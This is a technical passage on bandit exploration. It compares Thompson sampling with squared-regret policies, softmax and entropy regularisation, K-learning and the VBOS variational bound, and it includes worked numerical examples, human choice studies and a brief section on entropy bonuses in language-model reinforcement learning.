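The penalty is the variance multiplied by an average loss. The variance is $4P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability that arm 1 is better. This is twice the probability $2P(1-P)$ that Thompson calculated in 1935 for using the wrong treatment. The average loss is the simple average of the expected loss from pulling arm 2 if arm 1 is better and the expected loss from pulling arm 1 if arm 2 is better. In the running example, pulling K when U is better loses 0.641 on average, and pulling U when K is better loses 1.009, so the penalty is $0.853 \times 0.825 = 0.704$.

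Unlike entropy, this measure of decision uncertainty therefore depends on the stakes. It is 0.439 for the running example after a reward of 2 and 0.009 for the nearly tied arms. The probabilities of pulling each arm are still the same in both cases, because the penalty and the gap between the arms are both fifty times smaller when the arms are nearly tied.

Qu and colleagues also found that the strength of the penalty can't be tuned freely, because with any constant multiplier other than 1, there is some prior under which the agent permanently commits to an arm that may be the worse one.

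### Uncertainty versus tension

To judge Thompson sampling's penalty, Qu and colleagues needed an optimal policy for comparison. Under the usual objective, the best choice depends on how many rounds remain, so they replaced that objective with the sum of squared expected regrets over an infinite number of rounds. This sum is finite for Thompson sampling under mild conditions on the rewards. If a policy's sum is $S$, its Bayesian regret over $n$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{Sn}$, so the policy with the smallest $S$ has the best guarantee of this form, though not necessarily the smallest regret.

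This policy solves a Bellman equation, which weighs the squared regret of the current round against the squared regret the agent should expect later. With one known arm, the solution is simple. Only pulls of U teach anything, so the policy buys them as cheaply as possible. If the agent pulls U with probability $q$, its expected regret is $0.198 + 0.5q$, and its squared regret per expected pull of U is

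$$\frac{(0.198 + 0.5q)^2}{q}.$$

This is smallest at $q = 0.198/0.5 = 0.396$, where it equals 0.396. Thompson sampling's probability of 0.309 gives 0.402, which is almost as good, while always pulling U gives 0.487.

The two policies separate as the agent learns:

| Belief about U | Thompson sampling pulls U with probability | Squared-regret policy pulls U with probability |
|---|---|---|
| $N(0, 1)$, before any pull | 0.309 | 0.396 |
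| $N(1, 0.5)$, after a reward of 2 | 0.760 | 1 |
| $N(-0.5, 0.5)$, after a reward of −1 | 0.079 | 0.025 |

Thompson sampling fails most clearly in the middle row. U now has the higher posterior mean and is the only arm left to learn about, so the 24% of pulls that go to K are wasted. With normally distributed beliefs, the squared-regret policy always pulls U when U's posterior mean is above K's or less than 0.276 standard deviations below it. When U is unlikely to be the better arm, the squared-regret policy tries it only about once in forty rounds, compared with once in thirteen for Thompson sampling.

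Qu and colleagues describe this as the difference between uncertainty and tension. There is tension when one arm has the higher expected reward but pulling another would give the agent more information. Thompson sampling responds to uncertainty about which arm is better, whether or not there is any tension. In their example, the agent's belief is $N(1, 100)$ for one arm and $N(-1, 0.01)$ for another. The first arm has both the higher posterior mean and the greater uncertainty, so there is almost no reason to pull the second. But the first arm's standard deviation is 10, so the probability that it is the better arm is only 0.579. A Thompson sampling agent therefore pulls the second arm 42% of the time, losing 2 in expected reward each time and learning almost nothing.

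In a simulation with two arms, rewards of 0 or 1 and uniform priors, the squared-regret policy had about 30% less regret than Thompson sampling after 20 rounds. Information-directed sampling, a rule from Russo and Van Roy that chooses the probabilities with the smallest information ratio, did almost as well. With one known arm, it chooses the same probabilities as the squared-regret policy, because all the information comes from U and the gain is proportional to $q$.

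The squared-regret policy is hard to compute beyond small problems, and 20 rounds is a short test. But in principle, most of the improvement seems to be achievable with little computation. Qu and colleagues tried a policy that plans only the current pull and assumes that Thompson sampling will make all the later ones, and it closed about 90% of the gap. It also randomises between at most two arms in each round, however many there are, whereas Thompson sampling spreads its pulls over every arm that might be best.

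Scott Garrabrant's *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* defends probability matching without using regret. It considers an agent with many hypotheses about the world, each of which makes some action the best one. If the agent maximises the average probability, across hypotheses, of taking the best action, it always takes the action most likely to be best, which is K in the running example. Garrabrant replaces the ordinary average with a geometric one, so the agent maximises $q^{0.309}(1-q)^{0.691}$, where $q$ is the probability of pulling U. The maximum is at $q = 0.309$, which is Thompson sampling. A policy that never pulls U gets a value of zero, so the agent can't ignore the less likely hypothesis. Garrabrant also argues that, if the prior gives the truth some probability, the agent's chance of acting correctly tends to 1. This defence doesn't answer the complaint about stakes.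 A reader commenting on the post gives the example of a six-digit lock where a right guess pays 10, a wrong guess pays 1 and passing pays 9. A Thompson sampling agent never passes, because passing isn't the best action under any combination.

### Bias and slope in human choices

Psychologists have used the difference between bonuses and sampling to work out how people explore. For two arms with normal beliefs, Thompson sampling chooses arm 1 with probability

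$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right).$$

If we plot Thompson sampling's probability of choosing arm 1 against the difference in posterior means, the curve gets flatter as total uncertainty grows. It passes through one half when the means are equal, even if one arm is far more uncertain than the other. A UCB agent instead compares $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ with $c(\sigma_2 - \sigma_1)$, so its choices depend on the difference in uncertainty. If we add some random error to its choices, this difference shifts its curve sideways in favour of the more uncertain arm but doesn't change the slope.

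Samuel Gershman designed a task that varies the difference in uncertainty between two options separately from their total uncertainty. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras used it in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, where 116 people played 30 games of ten choices between two slot machines. Labels marked each machine as "safe", always paying the same amount, or "risky", paying a varying amount around a fixed mean. Pairing a risky machine with a safe one creates a difference in uncertainty, which should cause a bias. Two risky machines have more total uncertainty than two safe ones, which should lower the slope.

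Both predictions held. The bias differed between games in which the first machine was the risky one and games in which the second was, with no significant difference in slope. Two risky machines gave a flatter slope than two safe ones, with no significant change in bias. People might simply learn less well from two risky machines, which would also flatten the curve, so Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras also compared models of the individual choices. The terms are the difference in posterior means, the uncertainty bonus, and the difference in means divided by total uncertainty, which is the Thompson sampling term. Lower scores on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, are better:

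| Terms in the model | Bayesian information criterion | Pseudo-$R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 13,493 | 0.245 |
| Thompson sampling term | 17,262 | 0.075 |
| Difference in means and bonus | 12,874 | 0.317 |
| All three | 12,689 | 0.332 |

The combined model fits best, but Thompson sampling alone fits much worse than a model that ignores uncertainty, and adding it to the bonus model improves the fit only a little. Part of the reason is probably that Thompson sampling predicts almost perfect choices once a player knows what two safe machines pay, whereas people still make mistakes.

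Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, repeated the task with 31 people in a brain scanner. The bias again appeared clearly. The slope changed in the expected direction, but only weakly ($p = 0.07$), which they attributed to the small sample. The model with all three terms again fitted best. In simulations of the same games with the fitted weights, the combined rule also did better than either the UCB or the Thompson sampling version alone. Fan, Gershman and Phelps, in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, found a similar mixture in two studies with 985 people in total.

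This method of telling the mechanisms apart only works for two arms. With two, a Thompson sampling agent never favours the arm with the lower posterior mean, but *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* cautions that this property does not carry over to larger problems. If U has the belief $N(0,1)$ and two other arms each have the belief $N(0.1, 0.01)$, Thompson sampling pulls U about 44% of the time and each of the others about 28%. U is the most common choice despite having the lowest posterior mean, because the other two arms split the cases in which U's draw is low. In an experiment, this preference for U would look like the effect of an uncertainty bonus.

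## Entropy regularisation and when it equals Thompson sampling

A Thompson sampling agent spreads its choices because its beliefs leave open which arm is best. An agent can also spread its choices because its objective pays it to. Let $\pi_a$ be the probability with which the agent chooses arm $a$. An entropy-regularised agent picks the policy that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi_a\,\mu_a + \tau H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi_a \log \pi_a,$$

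where $\tau > 0$ is the temperature. The first term alone would make the agent greedy.

### The softmax policy

Raising $\pi_a$ slightly changes the objective at the rate $\mu_a - \tau\log\pi_a - \tau$. At the maximum this rate must be the same for every arm, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving some probability from one arm to another. So $\mu_a - \tau\log\pi_a$ equals the same constant $c$ for all arms, which gives $\pi_a = \exp((\mu_a - c)/\tau)$. The probabilities must add up to 1, and therefore

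$$\pi_a = \frac{\exp(\mu_a/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(\mu_b/\tau)}.$$

This is the softmax, or Boltzmann, policy. Substituting it into the objective shows that the maximum is the constant $c = \tau\log\sum_b\exp(\mu_b/\tau)$.

In the running example, the posterior means are 0 for U and 0.5 for K. A softmax agent pulls U with probability 0.007 at a temperature of 0.1 and with probability 0.475 at a temperature of 5. At a temperature of 0.62, the probability is 0.309, which matches Thompson sampling. But we had to know Thompson sampling's probability to find that temperature, because the softmax formula doesn't include the agent's uncertainty about U.

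### An exact match with Gumbel noise

For one kind of posterior the two rules are identical. The Gumbel distribution is a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the upper side. Suppose the agent's posterior for each arm is its mean $\mu_a$ plus independent Gumbel noise that averages zero and has the same scale $\tau$ for every arm. Then the draw $\tilde\theta_a$ satisfies

$$P(\tilde\theta_a \le x) = \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-\mu_a)/\tau - \gamma}\big),$$

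where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. The probability that arm $a$ has the highest draw follows in three steps:

1. Replace each draw by $T_a = \exp(-\tilde\theta_a/\tau)$. The highest draw now corresponds to the smallest $T_a$.
2. The formula above gives $P(T_a > s) = \exp(-\lambda_a s)$ with $\lambda_a = e^{-\gamma}e^{\mu_a/\tau}$. This is the distribution of the waiting time for an event that happens at a constant rate $\lambda_a$.
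3. When several such events compete, event $a$ comes first with a probability equal to its share of the total rate, $\lambda_a/\sum_b\lambda_b$. The factor $e^{-\gamma}$ cancels, which leaves the softmax formula.

So Thompson sampling with this posterior is the softmax policy, with the scale of the noise as the temperature. The expected maximum of the arms' means is $\tau\log\sum_b\exp(\mu_b/\tau)$, which is also the maximum of the regularised objective, so the entropy term $\tau H(\pi)$ is exactly the expected regret of the round. The temperature converts entropy into units of reward.

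With two arms, only the difference between the draws matters, and the difference between two such Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution. Thompson sampling therefore also matches softmax when K is known exactly and the belief about U is logistic. If the belief about U had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 but were logistic instead of normal, Thompson sampling would pull U with probability 0.288, the same as softmax at temperature 0.551.

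With more arms, a common scale means that the agent is equally unsure about all of them. This can be true before the first pull, but afterwards the agent knows more about the arm it pulled than about the others.

### Every random perturbation has its own regulariser

Economists already knew the Gumbel case from models of consumer choice. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) generalised it in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* to study how players learn in games. In their setting, a player adds random noise to each fixed pay-off and chooses the option with the highest total. They proved that, if the noise has a positive density everywhere and the choice probabilities vary smoothly, the same probabilities maximise expected pay-off plus some concave function $R(\pi)$ of the probabilities. The noise terms may depend on one another.

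The proof starts from the expected value of the winning total, $W(\mu) = \mathbb{E}[\max_a(\mu_a + \varepsilon_a)]$, where $\varepsilon_a$ is the noise on option $a$. Raise $\mu_a$ by a tiny amount, and the maximum rises by that amount in exactly the cases where $a$ wins. So the slope of $W$ in the direction of $\mu_a$ is the probability of choosing $a$. Because $W$ is convex, there is a concave function $R$ with

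$$W(\mu) = \max_\pi\Big[\sum_a \pi_a\mu_a + R(\pi)\Big],$$

and the policy that attains the maximum is the slope of $W$.

A posterior draw is a posterior mean plus noise, so this applies to each round of Thompson sampling. $W$ is the expected maximum from the discussion of optimism. For any posterior, $R$ at the agent's own policy is the expected regret of the round. In the running example, the expected regret is $0.698 - 0.346 = 0.352$.

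Abernethy, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Online Linear Optimization via Smoothing*, treat noise and regularisers as two ways of smoothing the maximum, which otherwise jumps from one option to another. They also give an explicit formula for a choice between two options. If U's belief is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and K is known, and $q$ is the probability of pulling U, the formula yields

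$$R = \sigma\,\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)\big).$$

Like Shannon entropy, this function is zero at $q = 0$ and $q = 1$ and highest at one half. It falls off slightly faster near the ends, so it pays less for rare choices. The difference is easy to miss for close contests and large for lopsided ones:

| Lead of K over U in posterior mean | Thompson sampling pulls U, $\sigma = 1$ | Softmax pulls U, $\tau = 0.62$ |
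|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.166 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.0016 |

But not every regulariser has an equivalent form of random noise. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that with four or more options, no random noise reproduces the choices that come from adding a multiple of $\sum_a\log\pi_a$ to the pay-off. Kim and Tewari (2019), in *On the Optimality of Perturbations in Stochastic and Adversarial Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, prove the same for Tsallis entropy, a variant of Shannon entropy that gives the best possible guarantee when an adversary sets the rewards. Regularisation therefore covers a larger family of choice rules than random noise does, and that family includes Thompson sampling.

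That statement is weaker than it may sound, because the regulariser depends on the noise, and in Thompson sampling the noise changes whenever the agent learns something. An agent with a fixed entropy bonus always uses the same regulariser.

### What a fixed temperature misses

If U's standard deviation is 0.01 instead of 1 and nothing else changes, the agent is practically certain that K is better, because U would have to lie 50 standard deviations above its expected value to win. Thompson sampling then pulls U with a probability of about $10^{-545}$. The softmax policy at a temperature of 0.62 still pulls U 30.9% of the time, because the means haven't changed. It therefore loses 0.154 per round for as long as it runs. It would need a temperature of 0.0004 to imitate Thompson sampling here.

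*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) shows that trying to fix the problem by steadily lowering the temperature does not work well, whatever the schedule. In its two-armed example, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 with probability $0.5 + \Delta$ and 0 otherwise, where $\Delta$ is below 0.5.

- If the temperature falls more slowly than $\Delta/\log(t\Delta^2)$, the agent pulls the worse arm too often even when it knows both means perfectly.
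- If the temperature is below $1/(c\log t)$ from the start, for some $c$ above 2, the agent can get stuck. Say the better arm pays 0 the first time. Its sample mean is then 0, and the chance of another try in round $t$ is below $t^{-c/2}$. These chances add up to a finite number, so there is a positive probability that the agent never tries the arm again, and regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

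Since $\Delta$ is below 0.5, a temperature low enough to avoid the first problem falls in the range that causes the second. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues avoid both problems by holding the temperature at 1 for a long opening phase and then dropping it, but the agent must know $\Delta$ and the number of rounds in advance to time the drop.

Their better repair gives each arm its own noise scale. The agent adds Gumbel noise to each arm's sample mean, with a scale proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_a}$, where $N_a$ is the number of times it has pulled arm $a$, and picks the arm with the highest total. The agent doesn't need to know $\Delta$, and its regret over $n$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt{kn}\log k$. The choice probabilities no longer follow the softmax formula.

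The rule is now nearly Thompson sampling. Kim and Tewari point out that with normal rewards of variance 1 and a flat prior, Thompson sampling adds normal noise of scale $1/\sqrt{N_a}$ to each sample mean, so the two differ only in the shape of the noise. Normal noise gives the smaller worst-case regret bound, of order $\sqrt{kn\log k}$.

The noise needs a long enough tail. In an example from Kim and Tewari, the true means are 1 and 0, and the noise is uniform between −1 and 1 before scaling. After ten rounds the agent has pulled the better arm once, with a reward of −1, and the worse arm nine times, with an average of 1/3. Its draws for the better arm lie between −2 and 0 and those for the worse arm between 0 and 2/3, so it never pulls the better arm again. Widening the uniform noise to slightly more than the UCB margin fixes this. The agent then scores each arm with a random point in its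 confidence interval, and Kim and Tewari prove a regret bound of the same order as UCB's.

Changing one shared temperature every round would not be enough either. In the earlier example with two well-tested arms and a third that the agent has tried only five times, Thompson sampling gives the arms probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Softmax at a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.76, 0.10 and 0.14. Because arms 2 and 3 have nearly equal posterior means, no single temperature would let the agent rule out one while still trying the other.

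### One unknown action among many

The same flaw affects a popular approach to reinforcement learning that treats choosing actions as a problem of inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews this approach. It assumes that the probability of an action being "optimal" is proportional to the exponential of its reward, and then infers which actions to take. The resulting policy maximises reward plus entropy. This equivalence is exact when actions have deterministic outcomes, and approximate otherwise.

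O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that these "probabilities" have little to do with the agent's actual beliefs about which action is best. Their counterexample is a bandit with $N$ actions and no noise:

- Action 1 pays 1.
- Action 2 pays either 2 or −2, and the agent gives each a probability of one half.
- The remaining actions pay 0.999.

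The best plan is to try action 2 once and then take whichever action is better. Action 2 is equally likely to be good or bad, and trying it when it is bad loses 3, so the Bayesian regret is 1.5. Thompson sampling tries action 2 with probability one half in each round until it knows which action is better. If action 2 is good, the first try comes one round late on average, for a regret of 1, and if it is bad, the single try gives a regret of 3. Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret is therefore 2.

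A softmax agent chooses among 100 actions, with a posterior mean of 0 for action 2 and about 1 for each of the others. At a temperature of 1, it tries action 2 with probability 0.0037, so it takes about 270 rounds on average to try it once. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 cuts the probability to about one in two million. Raising the temperature makes the choice closer to uniform, but the average wait still only falls towards 100 rounds. O'Donoghue and colleagues report that regret grows at least in proportion to the number of actions, $N$.

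The entropy bonus rewards this agent for spreading its choices over 98 actions known to be suboptimal. Its policy has an entropy of about 4.6, while its decision uncertainty is only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

O'Donoghue and colleagues fix the method by replacing each action's score, the posterior mean, with $\tau\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(\theta_a/\tau)]$, an average that gives extra weight to high values. For an action with a known reward, the new score equals the reward. For action 2 at a temperature of 0.1 it is 1.93, and a softmax over the new scores gives action 2 a probability of 0.99. The resulting rule, K-learning, has a regret of at most 2.2 on this problem. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) introduced K-learning, and in that paper the agent's uncertainty also sets the temperature.

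O'Donoghue and colleagues say that entropy-regularised methods can still do extremely well where finding informative actions isn't the hard part. But entropy alone gives the agent no reason to prefer the one action that would teach it something, as the counterexample shows.

### Entropy bonuses in training language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and receives a reward if the final answer is right. Some developers add an entropy bonus so that the model doesn't settle too early on one way of answering.

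Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) interpret this bonus in *Count Counts* as a refined version of epsilon-greedy, which usually takes the best-looking action and otherwise picks one at random. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, any softmax policy takes the action with the highest estimated value. Otherwise it takes another one, chosen in proportion to $\exp(-\text{gap}/\tau)$, where the gap is how far that action's value falls below the highest and $\tau$ is the temperature. If three actions have estimated values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and the temperature is 0.1, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.27. Nearly all of that probability goes to the action valued at 0.8, whereas plain epsilon-greedy would split it evenly between the two lower-valued actions.

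This is an improvement if the estimates are good, but it explores actions that look nearly best, and an action can look poor simply because the model has hardly tried it. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a bonus for novelty. A second network learns to predict random coin flips attached to each state the model visits, and its predictions shrink towards zero as visits accumulate, which gives a rough visit count. On six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 40.5% to 42.2%. Without one of the filters that remove irrelevant novelty, it fell to 38.9%, so directed exploration can also reduce accuracy.

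Plain entropy bonuses have had mixed results in this setting. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning model, describes two training runs of a small model with the same entropy coefficient. Entropy fell when the model trained on mathematics alone, but grew out of control when it trained on mathematics and code together. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) finds little gain from the bonus and attributes this to the enormous number of possible responses, of which very few are correct. This resembles a much larger version of the bandit with 98 useless actions. A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), notes strong results both with and without entropy bonuses and concludes that their importance depends heavily on the context.

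### When spreading the choices is the goal

Softmax falls short in the setting above because the agent's real aim is reward and the entropy term is only a means to it. In some other settings, varied choices are themselves the aim. For example, a chemist searching for drug candidates may want many good molecules, and someone who ignored an advert yesterday may respond better to a different one today.

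Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration*, study a bandit in which the agent should choose each arm in proportion to the exponential of its true mean reward. The target is thus the softmax policy $p$ that the agent would follow if it knew the means. They measure regret as the distance between the agent's choices and this target. One of their distances links directly to entropy regularisation, because for any policy $\pi$

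$$\sum_a \pi_a\theta_a + \tau H(\pi) = \tau\log\sum_b e^{\theta_b/\tau} - \tau D(\pi\,\|\,p),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $p$ is the target at temperature $\tau$. Getting closer to the target and scoring higher on the regularised objective are the same thing.

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh conclude that "sampling barely requires any exploration". Their algorithm tries every arm a few times, then samples from the softmax of the sample means, updating the means as it goes. If the number of initial tries grows as $\log n$, the total divergence over $n$ rounds grows no faster than a power of $\log n$. With a single try of each arm, the bound is worse by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of $n$. Adding a UCB bonus to the estimates, or even subtracting one, barely changes the guarantee.

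Exploration comes from the target, which gives every arm some probability. An agent that tracks it therefore keeps pulling every arm and eventually corrects an estimate that started out wrong by chance. A greedy agent in an ordinary bandit can stop pulling an arm after a few unlucky rewards and never correct its estimate.

The temperature determines how often each arm gets pulled. If there are two arms and one has an estimate 0.5 below the other's, the lower arm gets pulled about every third round at a temperature of 0.62, and about once in 22,000 rounds at 0.05. As the temperature goes to zero, the target puts all its weight on the best arm, the problem turns back into an ordinary bandit, and exploration matters again. The theorem also assumes that the agent can try every arm at least once, which is reasonable for ten adverts but impossible for the set of all answers a language model could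 write. The result is therefore of limited use for language models, even though Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh note that tuning a model to human preferences usually has the same kind of softmax target.

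## The variational bound that joins optimism, entropy and confidence bounds

A fixed entropy bonus ignores how uncertain the agent is about each arm. The exact regulariser behind Thompson sampling depends on that uncertainty, but it has a simple formula only in special cases, such as a choice between two arms. *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling* (O'Donoghue and Lattimore, 2021) gives a formula for any number of arms by using an upper bound instead of the exact regulariser. In this bound, each arm's exploration bonus has one part from optimism and one from entropy, and the bonus is also an upper confidence bound.

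The derivation starts from the exact identity in the discussion of optimism. The expected value of the best arm is a sum over arms, in which arm $a$ contributes its probability $p_a$ of being best times its average value when it is best. That average is the difficult part because it depends on the beliefs about every other arm. The bound replaces it with a quantity that depends only on the arm's own posterior and $p_a$.

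### Bounding an arm's value when it is best

Let $\theta$ be the mean reward of one arm and $p$ the probability that this arm is best. Pick any positive number $\tau$.

1. Write $\theta$ as $\tau\log\exp(\theta/\tau)$, which changes nothing. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so $\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid \text{best}] \le \tau\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(\theta/\tau) \mid \text{best}]$.
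2. The conditional average on the right is the contribution from the cases where the arm is best, divided by $p$. An exponential is never negative, so including the other cases can only raise the total. Hence $\mathbb{E}[\exp(\theta/\tau)\mid\text{best}] \le \mathbb{E}[\exp(\theta/\tau)]/p$.
3. Combining the two steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid \text{best}] \;\le\; \tau\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(\theta/\tau)] - \tau\log p.$$

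The first term on the right is the score that K-learning gives an arm. The other arms matter only through $p$, and the argument does not require the arms to be independent.

If the posterior is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the first term equals $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\tau)$. The bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid \text{best}] \;\le\; \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau} - \tau\log p.$$

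This holds at every temperature $\tau$, so we can use the temperature that makes the right-hand side smallest. A low temperature inflates the variance term and a high one inflates the logarithm. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\tau = \sigma/\sqrt{-2\log p}$, and substituting it back gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid \text{best}] \;\le\; \mu + \sigma\sqrt{-2\log p}.$$

For U in the running example, $p$ is 0.309 and the best temperature is 0.652. The bound on U's value when U is best is 1.534, and the true value is 1.141. Nearly three quarters of the gap comes from Jensen's inequality and the rest from step 2.

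| Belief about U | Probability that U is best | True excess over the mean, in standard deviations | Bound on the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N(0, 1)$ | 0.309 | 1.141 | 1.534 |
| $N(1, 0.5)$, after a reward of 2 | 0.760 | 0.409 | 0.740 |
| $N(-0.5, 0.5)$, after a reward of −1 | 0.079 | 1.866 | 2.255 |

The bound is proportionally closest when U is a long shot, and nearly twice the true excess when U is the favourite.

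### Half optimism, half entropy

At the best temperature, the variance term and the logarithm term both equal $\tfrac12\sigma\sqrt{-2\log p}$. This is because the variance term is proportional to $1/\tau$ and the logarithm term to $\tau$, and such a sum is smallest when its two parts are equal. For U, each term is 0.767.

The half that contains the variance is optimism, because it raises the value of an arm whose mean reward is uncertain. The half that contains the logarithm turns into entropy when we add up the arms. Weighting each arm by its probability of being best gives

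$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a\theta_a\big] \;\le\; \sum_a p_a\mu_a + \sum_a p_a\frac{\sigma_a^2}{2\tau_a} - \sum_a \tau_a\,p_a\log p_a,$$

and the last sum would be the ordinary entropy term $\tau H$ if every arm had the same temperature. Here each arm has its own, proportional to the agent's uncertainty about it. An arm whose reward the agent knows exactly has a temperature of zero, so it contributes nothing to the entropy term.

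At the best temperatures, the inequality is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a\theta_a\big] \;\le\; \sum_a p_a\big(\mu_a + \sigma_a\sqrt{-2\log p_a}\big).$$

In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.819 and the exact expected maximum is 0.698. The 0.819 is the sum of 0.346, the expected reward of Thompson sampling, and a bonus of 0.473, which is half optimism and half entropy.

The even split depends on the normal distribution. With the Gumbel posterior that makes Thompson sampling identical to softmax, an arm's average value when it is best is exactly $\mu_a - \tau\log p_a$, so the whole excess is an entropy term. In the bandit with one unknown action, which pays 2 or −2 with equal probability, the whole excess is optimism. The bound there is tightest as the temperature goes to zero, where it equals 2, exactly the action's value when it is best. The even split therefore doesn't show that a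 Thompson sampling agent is half optimistic and half random, because other posteriors divide the bonus differently, and even in the normal case the two halves add up to more than the true excess.

The bound is useless for posteriors with tails so heavy that $\mathbb{E}[\exp(\theta/\tau)]$ is infinite at every temperature $\tau$, because the right-hand side is then infinite too. O'Donoghue and Lattimore rule out such posteriors by assumption.

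In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) give a closely related inequality for an analyst who computes many estimates and reports the most striking one, such as the gene, out of 2,000, whose activity correlates best with weight loss. The reported estimate is too high on average, just as the draw for the winning arm is. If every estimate has normal-like errors of size $\sigma$ and the estimates alone determine the choice, the bias is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the choice. The bound for bandits implies the same limit when all arms are equally uncertain, because the square root is concave. For $k$ identical, independent normal arms, the limit is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log k}$. With two arms, this is 1.18 standard deviations, compared with a true expected maximum of 0.56. With a thousand arms, it is 3.72, compared with 3.24.

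### Policies that are optimistic enough

The right-hand side of the bound makes sense for any policy, whether or not its probabilities match the posterior. For normal posteriors, define

$$G(\pi) = \sum_a \pi_a\big(\mu_a + \sigma_a\sqrt{-2\log\pi_a}\big).$$

O'Donoghue and Lattimore define the optimistic set as all policies for which $G(\pi)$ is at least the expected maximum, $\mathbb{E}[\max_a\theta_a]$. Thompson sampling is always in this set because its policy, $\pi_a = p_a$, satisfies the inequality above.

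In the running example, a policy is in the set if it pulls U with a probability between 0.130 and 0.746. Thompson sampling pulls U with probability 0.309, well inside this range. The greedy rule never pulls U and has $G = 0.5$, short of the required 0.698. Softmax at a temperature of 0.1 pulls U with probability 0.007 and also falls outside the set.

The set shrinks as the agent learns. If U's standard deviation falls to 0.01, any policy in the set must pull K almost every time. Softmax with a fixed temperature of 0.62 still pulls U 30.9% of the time, so it is far outside the set.

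An agent whose policy is in the set in every round has low Bayesian regret. The proof takes four steps:

1. The expected regret of a round is $\mathbb{E}[\max_a\theta_a] - \sum_a\pi_a\mu_a$. For a policy in the set, the expected maximum is at most $G(\pi)$. The posterior means cancel, and the regret is at most the total bonus, $\sum_a\pi_a\sigma_a\sqrt{-2\log\pi_a}$.
2. Suppose the prior and the noise both have a standard deviation of at most 1 and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. After $N_a$ pulls of arm $a$, the variance $\sigma_a^2$ is then at most $1/(N_a+1)$.
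3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bonuses summed over all rounds are at most the square root of a product. One factor is the total entropy of the agent's policies, and the other is the sum over rounds and arms of $2\pi_a/(N_a+1)$.
4. The entropy is at most $\log k$ per round. In the other factor, successive pulls of an arm contribute $2$, then $2/2$, then $2/3$ and so on, so over $n$ rounds each arm contributes at most $2(1+\log n)$.

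Together these give

$$\text{Bayesian regret} \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,k\,n\,\log k\,(1+\log n)}.$$

With ten arms and a million rounds, this is at most 0.026 per round. The information-ratio argument gives a bound with no $\log n$, so this one is larger by a factor of about 3.8 at that length, ignoring constants. O'Donoghue and Lattimore say they wanted to know how close a policy has to be to Thompson sampling to have similar regret, rather than to find the tightest bound. They show that any policy in the set is close enough, but a good approximation gets harder to find as the set contracts.

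The regret bound in step 3 multiplies the two kinds of uncertainty, so it is small if the agent has become sure of its choices or has pulled the arms so often that their bonuses are tiny.

### Choosing the policy that maximises the bound

Since Thompson sampling's policy is in the set, the policy with the highest $G$ must be in it too. O'Donoghue and Lattimore call the resulting method variational Bayesian optimistic sampling, or VBOS. In each round, the agent computes the policy that maximises $G$ and draws its arm from that policy. $G$ is concave for every posterior, so a standard optimiser can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

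For normal posteriors we can nearly solve the problem by hand. Write $s_a = \sqrt{-2\log\pi_a}$ for the number of standard deviations in arm $a$'s bonus. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one arm to another can't raise $G$, which requires

$$\mu_a + \sigma_a\Big(s_a - \frac{1}{s_a}\Big) = v$$

for a common value $v$. Given $v$, this is a quadratic equation for each $s_a$, and $\pi_a = \exp(-s_a^2/2)$. The agent only has to search for the one number $v$ at which the probabilities add up to 1.

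In the running example K has no bonus, so $v$ is 0.5. For U, $s$ must then satisfy $s - 1/s = 0.5$, which gives $s = 1.281$, so the probability of pulling U is $\exp(-0.820) = 0.440$. This raises $G$ from 0.819 under Thompson sampling's policy to 0.844.

The three beliefs from earlier sections give these probabilities of pulling U, with K-learning included for comparison:

| Belief about U | Thompson sampling | VBOS | K-learning |
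|---|---|---|---|
| $N(0, 1)$ | 0.309 | 0.440 | 0.594 |
| $N(1, 0.5)$, after a reward of 2 | 0.760 | 0.779 | 0.803 |
| $N(-0.5, 0.5)$, after a reward of −1 | 0.079 | 0.155 | 0.305 |

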